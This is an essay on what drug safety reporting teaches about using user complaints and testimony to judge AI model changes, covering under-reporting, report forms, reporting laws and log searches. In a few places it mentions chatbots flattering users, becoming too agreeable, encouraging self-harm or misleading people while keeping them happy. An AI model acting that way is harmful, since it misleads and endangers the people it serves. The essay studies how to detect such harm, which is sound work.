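# What drug safety reporting teaches about using user testimony to judge changes to AI models

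## How drug safety reporting works and why complaints about AI models resemble it

Pharmacovigilance is the monitoring of medicines for harm after they go on sale. Much of it relies on spontaneous reports, which are accounts of suspected effects that patients, relatives, doctors or pharmacists choose to send in, outside any planned study. Regulators have worked with these reports for decades and know their faults. The reports are incomplete and influenced by publicity, and they don't show how many people took the drug without trouble.

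Developers of AI models now receive similar evidence. Thousands of users may write that a change to a chatbot harmed them, or that a model the company is about to withdraw has helped them, as many did when OpenAI retired GPT-4o. A drug regulator would use such reports to decide what to investigate. Finding out how many people the change affected, and whether it caused what users reported, requires other data.

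### What drug trials miss

Companies must test new drugs in clinical trials before selling them, and these trials are smaller than many patients would expect. In *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval*, Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues (2026) reviewed the public files on 498 medicines that the European Union approved between 2011 and 2023. The median number of people given a medicine before approval was 1,787 for ordinary medicines and 333 for orphan medicines, which treat rare diseases.

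Trials of that size can easily miss rare effects. If a drug causes a reaction in one person out of 1,000, the chance that all *n* people in a trial avoid it is (1 − 1/1,000)^*n*, which falls to 5% only when *n* reaches about 3,000. *Statistician expert witnesses in agreement on relative hazards* gives the rule of thumb that, to rule out a one-in-1,000 reaction with 95% to 99% confidence, researchers must follow some 3,000 to 5,000 patients without seeing a case. For a one-in-10,000 reaction, they need ten times as many. In a trial of the median size, 1,787 people, a one-in-1,000 reaction would fail to appear about one time in six, and a one-in-10,000 reaction about five times in six. Even if a case did appear, it would be weak evidence, since one heart attack among 1,787 adults could easily be chance. But if ten million people later take the drug, a one-in-10,000 reaction would injure about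 a thousand of them.

Testing before approval also misses delayed effects, because few people take the drug for long. Under an international guideline from 1994, makers of long-term medicines for non-life-threatening diseases should study at least 300 people for six months and 100 for a year. Bouwman and colleagues could confirm that 83 of 154 ordinary medicines for chronic use met the six-month figure. Another 14 fell short, and the public files gave no number for the other 57. Even a medicine that meets the guideline may have an effect that takes three years to appear.

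The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adds that trials enrol a narrow range of patients and do not always record adverse events well. After approval, the drug reaches people who have other illnesses and take other medicines, and some harms appear only in them.

### What a report contains and who sends it

The international rules, which appear in the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), require so little that a report can be two lines long. It needs an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, at least one suspect product, and at least one adverse event or other observation, such as an overdose. An adverse event is any unwelcome medical occurrence in a person exposed to the product, whether or not the product caused it. Reviewers hope for much more. FDA (2024), in its best-practice document for its own staff, describes a useful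 report as one with a narrative that covers when the problem began relative to the first dose, how it appeared, what the doctors tested and diagnosed, how they treated it, and how it ended. If the narrative lacks detail, reviewers can ask the reporter for laboratory results or the names of other medicines the patient took.

The FDA's definition of an adverse event covers more than side effects. It includes any failure of the drug to do what it should and events that follow from stopping it, such as withdrawal symptoms. A user's complaint that a model got worse, or that losing it caused distress, would therefore fit on a drug reporting form, but testimony of benefit would have no obvious place there. The FDA's general definition of a signal allows for beneficial effects, but its surveillance document deals only with harmful ones.

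In the United States, manufacturers must pass many of the reports they receive to the FDA. Patients, families and most health workers report voluntarily, either to the manufacturer or directly to the FDA, though health workers must report some events after vaccination. Who reports varies by country. In Germany, according to *Comparative Analysis of Drugs Frequently Suspected of Causing Adverse Drug Reactions*, professionals send most reports, although a survey found that only 43% of general practitioners knew they had a duty to do so. Patients there seem to describe effects in more detail than professionals do, and to say more about the burden on daily life.

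Companies do not have to search social media platforms that they do not run. If a company does search them in a planned way, the European rules class what it finds as solicited reports and keep them apart from spontaneous ones. Reports that people send after a news story or a lawsuit still count as spontaneous, so the spontaneous reports in a regulator's database include both prompted and unprompted accounts.

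### From intake to action

Reports about US drugs went into the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS). On 11 March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) and began to merge FAERS into it, along with the databases for vaccines, devices, foods and other products. Together, the older systems received about 6 million reports a year. The FDA updated the public FAERS data only quarterly, but it publishes AEMS reports in real time. Months after the launch, the FDA still says it is implementing AEMS. *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring System* (Lakhan, 2026) analysed more than 32 million reports from AEMS.

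After intake, staff code each event in a standard medical vocabulary so that "threw up" and "vomiting" get the same code. For a drug with a new active ingredient, reviewers generally read incoming reports every week for the first three years. They also run software that looks for disproportionality, which means an effect appears more often in reports about one product than in reports about all the others. A pattern that seems to deserve investigation is called a signal. A team ranks each signal by its seriousness and its effect on public health, writes a case definition (the fixed criteria a report must meet to count), gathers the matching reports into a case series, and compares them with the medical literature, trial data and large collections of health records. If the evidence supports the concern, the FDA can change the label, warn doctors and patients, order a study, restrict how doctors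 prescribe the drug, or suspend or withdraw it.

Few individual reports lead to action, but reports contribute to a large share of the decisions regulators eventually take. According to the FDA's *Office of Surveillance and Epidemiology 2023 Annual Report*, the agency received 2,160,304 FAERS reports that year and opened 206 new safety signals for marketed drugs. FAERS data helped to identify or evaluate just over 60 of those signals, and the rest drew on other sources such as published papers. *The completeness of adverse drug reaction reports in South Africa* cites analyses in which spontaneous reports formed the basis of 57% of new FDA regulatory actions in 2009 and contributed to 52% of label changes in 2010. Those figures are old, and they measure how often reports prompted the regulator to act, not how often the reports were right.

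### Why a count is not a rate and a signal is not a cause

A rate has a numerator, the number of people who suffered the effect, and a denominator, the number exposed. A reporting database supplies a distorted version of the first and nothing of the second. Let *N* be the number of people exposed, *p* the share of them who suffer the effect, and *f* the reporting fraction, meaning the share of real cases that anyone reports. Leaving aside mistaken reports and duplicates, the expected number of reports is

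*R* = *N* × *p* × *f*

and an outsider sees only *R*. Take two invented drugs. A million people use drug A, one in 1,000 has the reaction, and 5% of those cases reach the regulator, which makes 50 reports. Drug B has 100,000 users, one in 200 has the reaction and 10% of cases reach the regulator, which again makes 50 reports. Drug B is five times as dangerous. By the same arithmetic, a tripling of complaints after a model update could mean three times the harm. It could also mean three times the users, or a television programme that told people where to complain.

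FDA reviewers can partly adjust for how widely a drug is used by dividing reports by the number of prescriptions that pharmacies dispensed. They call the result a reporting ratio and do not treat it as an incidence rate. Dividing by *N* leaves *p* × *f*, and *f* is still unknown. The prescription total is also an estimate. The FDA removed duplicate reports from its internal copy of FAERS in 2023 but left them in the public data, so an outsider's count can exceed the agency's own.

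Research on chatbots has run into this problem. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) draws on 185 volunteered accounts, of which 15, or 8.1%, named Character.AI, a service for talking with artificial characters. To judge from this whether Character.AI is safer or more dangerous than its rivals, we would need to know how many people use each service and how readily they come forward. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) includes the denominator in its question: among conversations in which US users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, in how many per year does the system encourage self-harm or fail to discourage it? The incidents that the paper could match to that question were mostly injuries, lawsuits and general warnings about chatbots. Conversations that go well do not make the news, so a collection of such incidents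 cannot show how many of these conversations there were in total.

Even an accurate rate would not show the cause. A person who falls ill while taking a drug might have fallen ill anyway, or the illness might come from the disease the drug was prescribed to treat. Likewise, a person may start talking to a chatbot at night because they are already in crisis. For this reason, the FDA defines a signal as information that suggests a possible causal link and is strong enough to justify checking. The agency publishes current signals in a quarterly list, *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*, and warns that being listed does not mean a drug has the risk. Some of the FDA's investigations end with no action.

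To judge whether a product caused the effect in a single case, reviewers consider timing, whether similar products are known to have the same effect, biological plausibility, the quality of the information and other possible explanations. Timing includes dechallenge, which means stopping the product to see whether the effect goes away, and rechallenge, which means restarting it to see whether the effect returns. Several standard methods combine these factors into a verdict, but the FDA notes that nobody has validated any of them. Still, the agency accepts that a well-documented positive rechallenge or case of a rare condition that drugs usually cause may be enough to establish the link.

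### Where AI models fit the comparison

A model is the trained system that writes a chatbot's answers, while ChatGPT is a service that has run many models under one name. A model change is any update, replacement, rerouting, restriction or retirement that alters the model a user gets. Retirement means the developer stops offering the model. Routing means the service chooses which of several models answers each message, so the model may change during a conversation without the user asking. A snapshot is a fixed, dated version of a model that the developer can run again later.

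Complaints about models share the basic weakness of drug reports: the people who submit them are self-selected. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) had to appeal for its cases through channels that reached few people. Proposals for AI reporting systems, including *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), take medical reporting as a precedent and share its biases. Under-reporting means that some real cases never reach the system. The Weber effect is a claimed rise in reports for about two years after a launch, followed by a decline, though *Diverging Safety Signals* found it for only one of three drugs for spinal muscular atrophy. Stimulated reporting is a rise in reports caused by publicity, warnings, lawsuits or campaigns. Notoriety bias means that people are more likely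 to report a case when the product is already suspected of causing that effect.

Reports can also misidentify the product. People who take a generic drug often report it under the brand name, or name the wrong generic, and FDA reviewers may be unable to tell which pill was involved. Reports about chatbots have a similar problem. The form for second-hand accounts in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* offers a choice of platforms such as ChatGPT and Replika, but a relative filling it in is unlikely to know which model was answering at the time.

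### Where the comparison breaks

The developer of a model has usage logs, and no drug company has anything like them. The developer can count how many people used the model on a given day and search their conversations for signs of trouble, so it may have the denominator that outsiders lack. Developers already use language models to estimate what share of users have certain kinds of conversations, such as crisis-level ones. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* calls these tools imperfect and asks companies to share anonymised data on adverse events, including borderline ones, with independent researchers. That request matters because the company that holds the data is also the one users are complaining about. Logs also cover only the conversations themselves, so they won't show that a user stopped sleeping, left a job or got better unless the user mentions it.

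Drugs also change slowly, and manufacturers print a lot number on the package, so reviewers can sort reports by lot when they suspect a bad batch. A developer can change an AI model overnight for everyone without announcing it, and users have no package to check. *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models* argues that medical-style monitoring needs adapting for health chatbots, because developers update them continuously and their answers vary by chance and with the course of the dialogue. Two people using the same model may therefore have had very different exposures. A sudden change does help investigators in one way if the developer records it, because they know the exact date and can rule out the change as the cause of complaints that began earlier.

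Rechallenge, or repeating the exposure to see whether the reaction returns, is easier with models than with drugs. A doctor who repeats a drug reaction has to put a patient at risk again. A developer that has kept a snapshot of the old version can send the old and new versions the same messages a thousand times each and compare the answers without exposing anyone. This directly tests users' claims that the new version is colder or flatters them more, but it doesn't test how the answers affected the people who read them.

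Confirming a reported harm is harder for models than for most drugs. When patients report liver damage, a blood test can confirm it even if the cause is in doubt, and case definitions rely on such results. No laboratory test exists for attachment to a model or grief at losing one. Psychiatric side effects of drugs raise the same problem, and researchers use interviews and questionnaires to assess them. They could do the same with model users, but the answers would still be self-reports, and users campaigning to save a model know which answers would help their campaign.

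## Collecting reports about AI models in a form that can be used

A report about an AI model, such as "I use this app, and since the update I can't sleep", could meet the same bare minimum as a drug report but still have too little detail to investigate. It leaves out which model the person was using, exactly when the trouble began and what else changed that week. *Factors associated with the completeness of information*, which deals with drug reports in Germany, warns that missing clinical details can make it impossible to assess the cause. Reporters don't always answer follow-up questions, so the form should include questions about the important details from the start.

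### What the form should ask

*Comparison of the Completeness of Spontaneously Reported Adverse Drug Reactions* describes vigiGrade, a tool that the World Health Organization's monitoring centre in Uppsala uses to score how complete drug reports are. Timing matters most in this score, which starts at 1 and falls by 50% for a missing time to onset, by 30% for a missing age, sex, outcome or reason for treatment, and by 10% for other gaps. The researchers could not calculate the score for their own data because the databases lacked essential variables. Reports about AI models can be graded later only if the form includes the right fields from the start.

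For a model, the equivalent of time to onset is the time between the model change and the start of the effect. The form should ask when the person began using the model, when they noticed a difference, when the effect started and whether it continues. It should also ask how the person was doing before the change, since an update in March can't have caused sleep problems that were already there in February.

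*Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024) applies drug monitoring to AI in health care. They want each report to give the system's version, the sequence of events before the error and any other systems that affected the result. Most chatbot users can't supply the version, but a form inside the app could fill it in from the account's records, including which model answered each message if the service switches between models. The other systems might include the user's saved instructions, the app's memory of earlier chats, or a companion app built on another company's model. A change to any of these can alter the answers even if the model stays the same.

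The form should separate what changed in the model from what changed in the person. A developer can check a report that "the replies got shorter" against logs or a snapshot, but "I stopped sleeping" needs a different kind of evidence. A single box labelled "What happened?" will mix the two. Unlike a drug form, it also needs a place for lost benefit: what the person used the model for, what it helped them do, and what they have tried since.

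The conversation log lets an investigator repeat the exchange, but it also contains private matters, often about relatives who haven't consented to sharing them. The form should let people choose which dates to share conversations from and who may read them. Balendran and colleagues suggest keeping sensitive data in private databases that only the bodies analysing it can access. They also point out that automatic logs lack context and are hard to interpret, so a log can't replace the person's own account. Refusing to share a log shouldn't disqualify a report, because the people with the most painful conversations may be the least willing to share them.

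Drug reviewers ask about other medicines. The equivalent for AI models is to ask what else changed in the same weeks, such as an illness, a bereavement, a new job, a new medicine or another app. Unless the form explains that everyone gets this question, people may think it means they are not believed.

Finally, the form should ask how the person heard about it, and whether a user group, journalist or lawyer encouraged them to report or supplied any wording. The answers let analysts compare prompted reports with unprompted ones, which drug databases mix together. Prompting doesn't in itself make a report more or less true. An account identifier would help reviewers link duplicate posts by the same person.

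### A vague testimony and a usable report

Suppose a user posts: "They killed my best friend overnight. The new version is cold and dead and I've been a wreck ever since. Give us the old one back!" Staff can't turn this into a usable report by editing it. They have to ask her questions and check the account record. The result, in this invented case, might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
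| Model and version | Version 3 until 3 March, version 4 from 4 March (from the account record) |
| Use before the change | About an hour every evening since the previous June |
| Change in the model | Replies about her day fell from several paragraphs to two or three sentences and no longer end with a question |
| Effect on the user | Sleeps about four hours a night since 6 March, against six or seven before; missed two days of work |
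| Lost benefit | The evening chat helped her keep a regular bedtime |
| Return to the old version | Used version 3 through another service from 14 to 20 March; the replies felt familiar but her sleep did not improve |
| Other possible causes | Her employer changed her shifts on 1 March; no new medicines or illness |
| Conversation log | The developer's staff may read chats from 20 February to 13 March; outside researchers may not |
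| How she heard of the form | A user group asked its members to report; no lawyer involved |
| Follow-up | Agrees to one telephone call |

The developer can now send her old messages to both versions and see whether the replies got shorter. It is more doubtful that the update affected her sleep, since her shifts changed three days before it and a week with the old version did not help. Her original post left out both facts. Where she doesn't know an answer, staff should write only "unknown".

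### What a plain-language form changed at the FDA

A form this long might put people off, so the wording matters. Until 2013, American consumers and health professionals reported drug reactions to the FDA on the same voluntary form. RAPS (2015), a society for regulatory professionals, reports that the agency introduced a separate consumer form that June. *Switch in Adverse Event Reporting Forms Increased Quality and Quantity of Reports* (Brennan, 2019) gives an example of the change: the old form asked "Event Abated After Use Stopped or Dose Reduced?", while the new one asks in ordinary words whether the problem stopped after the person lowered the dose or stopped using the product.

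Muñoz, Delcher and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of a New Consumer Form*, studied reports that reached the FDA directly from 2011 to 2015. They estimated an immediate increase of 499 consumer reports in the month after the switch to the new form. They classed 64.9% of consumer reports on the new form as well documented, compared with 37.8% on the old one. Details that help reviewers judge cause also became much more common. The share of reports that included a start date for the product rose by 43 percentage points, while the share with medical history rose by 27 points, dechallenge by 19 and rechallenge by 29.

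The increase of 499 is a statistical estimate of the jump above the earlier trend, and the raw monthly counts suggest a smaller rise. In Brennan, they ranged from 521 to 906 reports before the change and from 726 to 1,349 after it. About 35% of reports on the new form were still poorly or only moderately documented. The study measured completeness, and a complete report can still be wrong.

The result is encouraging for developers because a better form raises the reporting fraction, but this also means that complaints can go up while harm stays the same. A developer that launches a friendlier form in the same week as a new model will struggle to tell their effects apart. Developers should record the date of every change to the form as carefully as changes to the model.

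### Who should have to report, and to whom

Proposals for AI reporting systems generally accept reports from both companies and the public, but differ over whom the law should require to report. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025), Gailmard, Spence and colleagues compared 11 existing systems, from drug safety to data breaches. They would require core AI developers to report a narrow set of severe events, and let users and businesses that build on the models report voluntarily. The duty would fall on developers because they know most about how their systems fail, and it would be narrow because a broad duty would overwhelm agencies with minor reports. To encourage honesty, the proposal would protect companies from punishment if they reported promptly, unless they had been wilfully negligent or committed misconduct.

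CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes a wider system in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*. Organisations would have to report certain incidents, individuals and groups could report others voluntarily, and a third channel would take reports from the public, journalists and watchdogs. One authority would set the minimum contents of a report so that agencies could combine their data. CSET favours making some reports mandatory partly because voluntary reporting in health care missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. Balendran and colleagues focus less on mandatory reporting, but want anyone who comes into contact with a medical AI system, from patients to researchers, to be able to report.

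Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, don't recommend a single system. They set out seven choices that a designer has to make:

- the goal, either learning from incidents or holding someone accountable
- who submits reports and who receives them
- the type of incident (safety, rights or security)
- how far the danger has gone, from a hazard through a near miss to actual harm
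- whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory
- whether reporters are named, confidential or anonymous
- what the recipient does with the reports

After reviewing nine American industries, Wei and Heim conclude that one reporting system seldom serves both learning and accountability, because people who fear a fine won't volunteer their mistakes. Aviation avoids this problem by having NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, run a confidential system that has received more than 2 million reports since 1975. A railway version, also run by NASA, attracted only 23 of about 800 companies. Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would transfer easily to AI, where competing developers are reluctant to share information.

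Who should receive reports depends partly on what the reports are for. Gailmard and colleagues would send them to existing agencies, so the FDA would receive reports of medical failures and the road safety agency would receive those about cars. CSET wants an independent outside body to receive reports and a new agency to investigate the most significant incidents. Balendran and colleagues would put non-sensitive reports on public platforms such as GitHub, as programmers do with software bugs. Wei and Heim don't prescribe a recipient. In the industries they reviewed, regulators usually oversee the reports that companies must file and often take reports from the public too, while agencies without regulatory powers mostly run non-punitive systems meant for learning. For AI, they also see a benefit in having users report to companies. In a European Commission poll they cite, 81% of consumers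 with a product problem had reported it to the retailer or service provider, 26% to the manufacturer and 10% to a government agency.

Neither the developer nor an outside body should be the only recipient of complaints about a model change. The developer has the logs and model snapshots but is also the subject of the complaints. An outside body may be more trusted, but it can't look up which model answered on a given date. Drug regulation lets people report to either the manufacturer or the FDA, and requires manufacturers to pass reports on to the FDA.

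That arrangement depends on the manufacturer. Reports sent straight to the agency made up only 5% of the total from January 2004 to June 2014, and one in 10 serious or unexpected events missed the deadline, according to Psychiatric News' *1 in 10 Serious or Unexpected Adverse Drug Events Not Reported*. In a study described in Drug Topics' *Incomplete AERs compromise drug safety monitoring*, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices blamed manufacturers for a large number of low-quality reports. A developer could avoid the delay by sending each report to an outside body as soon as the user submits it, with the model version attached automatically. This seems the most practical combination for model changes, although the outside body would need a way to sort the reports. Wei and Heim warn that product complaints can overwhelm a system meant for safety.

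### What happened when AI devices entered the FDA's system

One mandatory reporting system already covers some AI. Makers of medical devices must tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause such harm if they recurred. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined how well this works for the roughly 950 AI devices authorised by August 2024. Their final dataset linked 823 devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Most of the reports concerned two products: a laboratory system that identifies microbes and an app that measures blood glucose.

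The reports lacked basic facts. None gave the location of the event. For 73%, the database did not show whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% for medical devices in general. The date of the event was missing from 32%, compared with 22% for devices in general. Since two products dominate the data, these gaps may partly reflect how two companies fill in forms.

The categories were also misleading. The database listed two deaths, both among users of the glucose app, but in one case the family said the death was unrelated, and in the other there was no evidence that the device was involved. A maker of heart-scan software filed a missed diagnosis as an injury, then found that a human analyst had made the mistake. Many "malfunctions" of the glucose app were user errors, such as using an expired cartridge. Counting reports also couldn't establish which product was more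 dangerous, because the database didn't record how much each product was used.

More careful form-filling would fix some of this, but Babic and colleagues judged the system inadequate for a deeper reason: it collects individual events, while many AI faults appear only across a large group. Suppose a device gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, and 30 of them turn out to have it. No single prediction is clearly a malfunction, because a patient with an 80% chance of disease may still be healthy. The device's bad miscalibration is clear only across the whole group. Similarly, if a chatbot becomes slightly too agreeable, each conversation may look acceptable, and the change shows up only when someone compares thousands. Doctors who find a tool useless may also ignore it without filing a report. Babic and colleagues therefore want manufacturers to submit quarterly updates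 on changes in training data, conditions of use and performance.

A later study suggests that reports are useful but risky to rely on. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices, of which manufacturers had recalled 43. They searched the FDA's reports and the safety notices that manufacturers had issued in 18 European countries. Half of the 16 devices that appeared in both sources had been recalled, but 22 of the 43 recalled devices appeared in neither. The search matched devices by name and may have missed some entries, but a lack of reports is still poor evidence that a device is safe.

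### Legal duties in December 2026

The main European and American laws on AI incidents concentrate on severe harm and leave out most of what users say about model changes. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. It has a start date of 2 August 2026, but the high-risk rules it depends on now start later. The European Parliament adopted a package of amendments in June 2026, and *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that they mainly gave Brussels more time. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives the new deadlines as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and August 2028 for others. Until those dates, Article 73 appears to have little to apply to.

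Even after those dates, it will not cover most ordinary chatbot use. The high-risk uses listed on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include marking exams, sorting job applications and scoring credit, but not talking to a general-purpose chatbot about one's day.

A separate European duty, in Article 55, already requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The office's enforcement powers over such models date from August 2026, according to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026). The Commission has published a template for these reports, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Act counts serious harm to a person's health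 as a serious incident, so a psychiatric emergency that a chatbot caused could qualify. Distress at losing a model probably would not, and the Act has no category for lost benefit. The developer also has to decide whether a user's account meets the definition.

California's SB 53 is in force, and Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal where developers and members of the public can confidentially report "critical safety incidents". Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) summarises these as tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that leads to death or bodily injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury. A user's depression worsening after an update would not qualify. Large developers have 15 days to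 report an incident. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, they have 24 hours to tell the authorities if there is an imminent danger. The state will publish its first summary of incidents in 2027, and Johnson (2025), writing for CalMatters, notes that it will not name the models.

New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027 and give developers 72 hours to disclose an incident, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The public will also be able to report incidents. IRMI, an insurance publisher, lists what a report must contain: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. The list doesn't include the model's version, the user's circumstances or other possible causes. Like California's law, the Act concerns critical safety incidents, so it will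 not cover ordinary accounts of psychological harm or lost benefit.

China comes closest to imposing a duty that covers such accounts. According to Wei and Heim, its 2023 rules on generative AI require service providers to give users a channel for reporting problems, but the reports go to the company itself. Elsewhere, users who object to a model change mostly depend on whatever channel the developer offers. In 2025, Wei and Heim found that some developers had no channel for reporting harm, and that existing forms did not always include a question about what had happened.

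## Under-reporting: how much a count of reports leaves out

Even a developer with a well-designed form will hear from only some of the people its model harms. Drug regulators have the same problem, and medical researchers have measured its size by looking for cases of harm themselves and checking how many also reached the reporting system.

### How many drug reactions go unreported

*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that estimated under-reporting. In each study, researchers searched intensively for adverse reactions in hospitals or general practice, then compared what they found with the reports in the local, regional or national system. The studies gave 43 estimates of under-reporting, with a median of 94%, meaning that only about six of every 100 reactions the researchers found were in the reporting system. The middle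 half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%.

Doctors under-report even serious reactions. In five studies in general practice, median under-reporting was 80% for the more serious reactions, compared with 95% for all reactions. In five hospital studies, under-reporting was 95% for the more serious reactions. Nineteen studies each looked for a particular serious reaction to a particular drug, and their median under-reporting was 85%.

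These figures are old, and they depend on how hard the researchers searched. A thorough search finds mild reactions that a doctor might reasonably not report, which makes 94% seem worse than it is. But no search finds everything, so the true share of unreported cases may be higher than 94%.

### Why people don't report

In 1976 a British physician named Inman listed the reasons doctors fail to report adverse drug reactions, which became known as the "seven deadly sins". García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, used an expanded version of the list to sort the findings of 65 studies. Ignorance, which includes not knowing how to report and believing that only serious or unexpected reactions need reporting, came up in 86.2% of the studies. Lethargy, which covers lack of time, lack of interest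 and forgetting, came up in 84.6%.

Those percentages are shares of studies, and the shares of people are much lower. In the studies that mentioned ignorance, an average of 37.8% of respondents said it affected their reporting, and the average for lethargy was 33.3%. Many professionals also thought it nearly impossible to be certain that a drug had caused the reaction, or feared looking ridiculous if they reported a mere suspicion. Their age, sex and experience made little difference. One weakness of the surveys is that none of the 65 papers described the professionals who didn't respond, and people who ignore questionnaires may well ignore reporting forms too.

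Patients often don't know that they can report a drug reaction. *Factors affecting patient reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Al Dweik, Stacey and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 21 studies. In the seven that measured awareness, about 75% of participants had not heard of the reporting systems, with a range from 44% in Portugal to 94% in one British study. Other patients found the forms difficult, or saw no point in reporting a reaction they expected to go away once they stopped the drug.

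Patients who did report often wanted to spare others the same experience. Some reported because they felt their doctor hadn't taken them seriously. In two British surveys, 62% and 86% of respondents thought only serious reactions, such as those that put someone in hospital or affected daily life, were worth reporting. Patient reports will therefore over-represent severe reactions and under-represent mild or temporary ones.

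### What raises reporting, and how unevenly

Training increases reporting, at least for a while. *Improving adverse drug event reporting by healthcare professionals* (Shalviri, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2024), a Cochrane review, covers 15 studies of attempts to get hospital staff and other professionals to report more. An education session combined with a reminder card and a reporting form roughly tripled the number of reports, though the reviewers had low certainty in this result and the plausible range is 1.5 to 5.9 times. In one study, adding questions about drug reactions to a standard discharge form about doubled the number. The evidence on letters, payments and links in electronic records was too weak to show whether they work.

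After the education sessions, reports of serious reactions rose 3.3-fold, reports of unexpected reactions 4.7-fold and reports about new drugs 8.7-fold, although the last figure comes from only two studies and is very imprecise. An analyst who didn't know about the training might conclude that new drugs had become more dangerous than old ones. None of the 15 studies counted false reports, so nobody can say how many of the extra reports described real reactions. The effect of training also wears off, as García-Abeijon and colleagues note, so the reporting fraction may rise one year and fall the next.

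### Why multiplying by 17 doesn't work

Multiplying the number of reports by a single factor doesn't give a reliable count of cases, because estimates of the reporting rate vary widely. If 6% of cases reach the system, each report stands for about 17 cases, and a hundred reports for about 1,700. The middle half of Hazell and Shakir's estimates runs from about 6 to 50 cases per report, so a hundred reports could stand for anything from 560 to 5,000 cases, and half of the estimates lie outside that range.

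The median covers a mixture of drugs, reactions, countries and years, but correcting a particular count requires the reporting fraction for that drug and effect in that country at that time. Publicity also raises this fraction, which reduces under-reporting but makes one month's count harder to compare with the next. Multiplying a count to correct for under-reporting also treats every report as a real case, when some are mistaken.

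For AI models, differences in the reporting fraction can reverse a comparison. Take two invented models with a million users each:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| People harmed | 100 | 400 |
| Share of them who report | 20% | 2% |
| Reports | 20 | 8 |
| Reports multiplied by 17 | 340 | 136 |

Model B harms four times as many people as model A, but A receives two and a half times as many complaints. Knowing the denominator doesn't help, because it is the same for both. Multiplying both counts by 17 overstates the harm from A more than threefold and understates the harm from B by about two-thirds. It also leaves the two models in the wrong order, as any shared multiplier would. The right multipliers are 5 for A and 50 for B, but no one can work them out from the reports alone. B would receive more complaints than A only if more than 5% of the people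 it harmed reported the harm.

The middle half of Hazell and Shakir's estimates runs from 2% of reactions reported to 18%, a ninefold range, so a tenfold difference in reporting is plausible. Some of that spread must come from differences in how the studies searched for reactions. Still, it would be optimistic to assume that two chatbots with different users and different faults have the same reporting fraction.

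The same thing can happen to one model over time. Suppose an update doubles the number of people harmed but makes the harm harder to notice, so the reporting fraction falls from 10% to 2%. Complaints would drop by 60%, and the developer might conclude that the update was a success.

### Who is likely to be missing from reports about models

People can't report a harm they don't recognise, and two studies of chat logs suggest that this matters for chatbots. In one of them, *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the four authors work. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead the user to false beliefs, or that the user was handing over moral judgements or important personal decisions to the chatbot. Among conversations that users had chosen to rate, those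 with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. The study measured approval, from which it is fairly safe to infer that these users would rarely complain.

In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) of OpenAI used AI models as judges to search ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain behavior that broke OpenAI's published rules for its models. In some of them, the judges found faults that the users apparently hadn't noticed. But because the search starts from a worsening mood, it is likely to miss a chatbot that misleads people while keeping them happy.

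The rest is inference. People who followed a chatbot's advice into an embarrassing situation may be too ashamed to describe it, just as some doctors fear looking foolish. Someone who has deleted the app will not see a reporting form inside it. Someone in the middle of a psychotic episode is unlikely to fill in a form about model versions, and may think only the chatbot is telling the truth. Users who are attached to a model, write well and belong to an online community are much better placed to report. If these guesses are right, retiring a model would produce many reports of loss and few reports of relief from people it had harmed. We have no percentages for any of these effects, and a developer shouldn't invent one to adjust its counts.

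### Searching the logs

Usage logs can reveal problems that nobody reports, but only if the developer decides to search for them. In early 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigators were looking for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress. According to the MIT Media Lab's copy of the article, executives were receiving emails that March from users about strange, revelatory conversations. The company did not yet have a measurement to compare with these reports.

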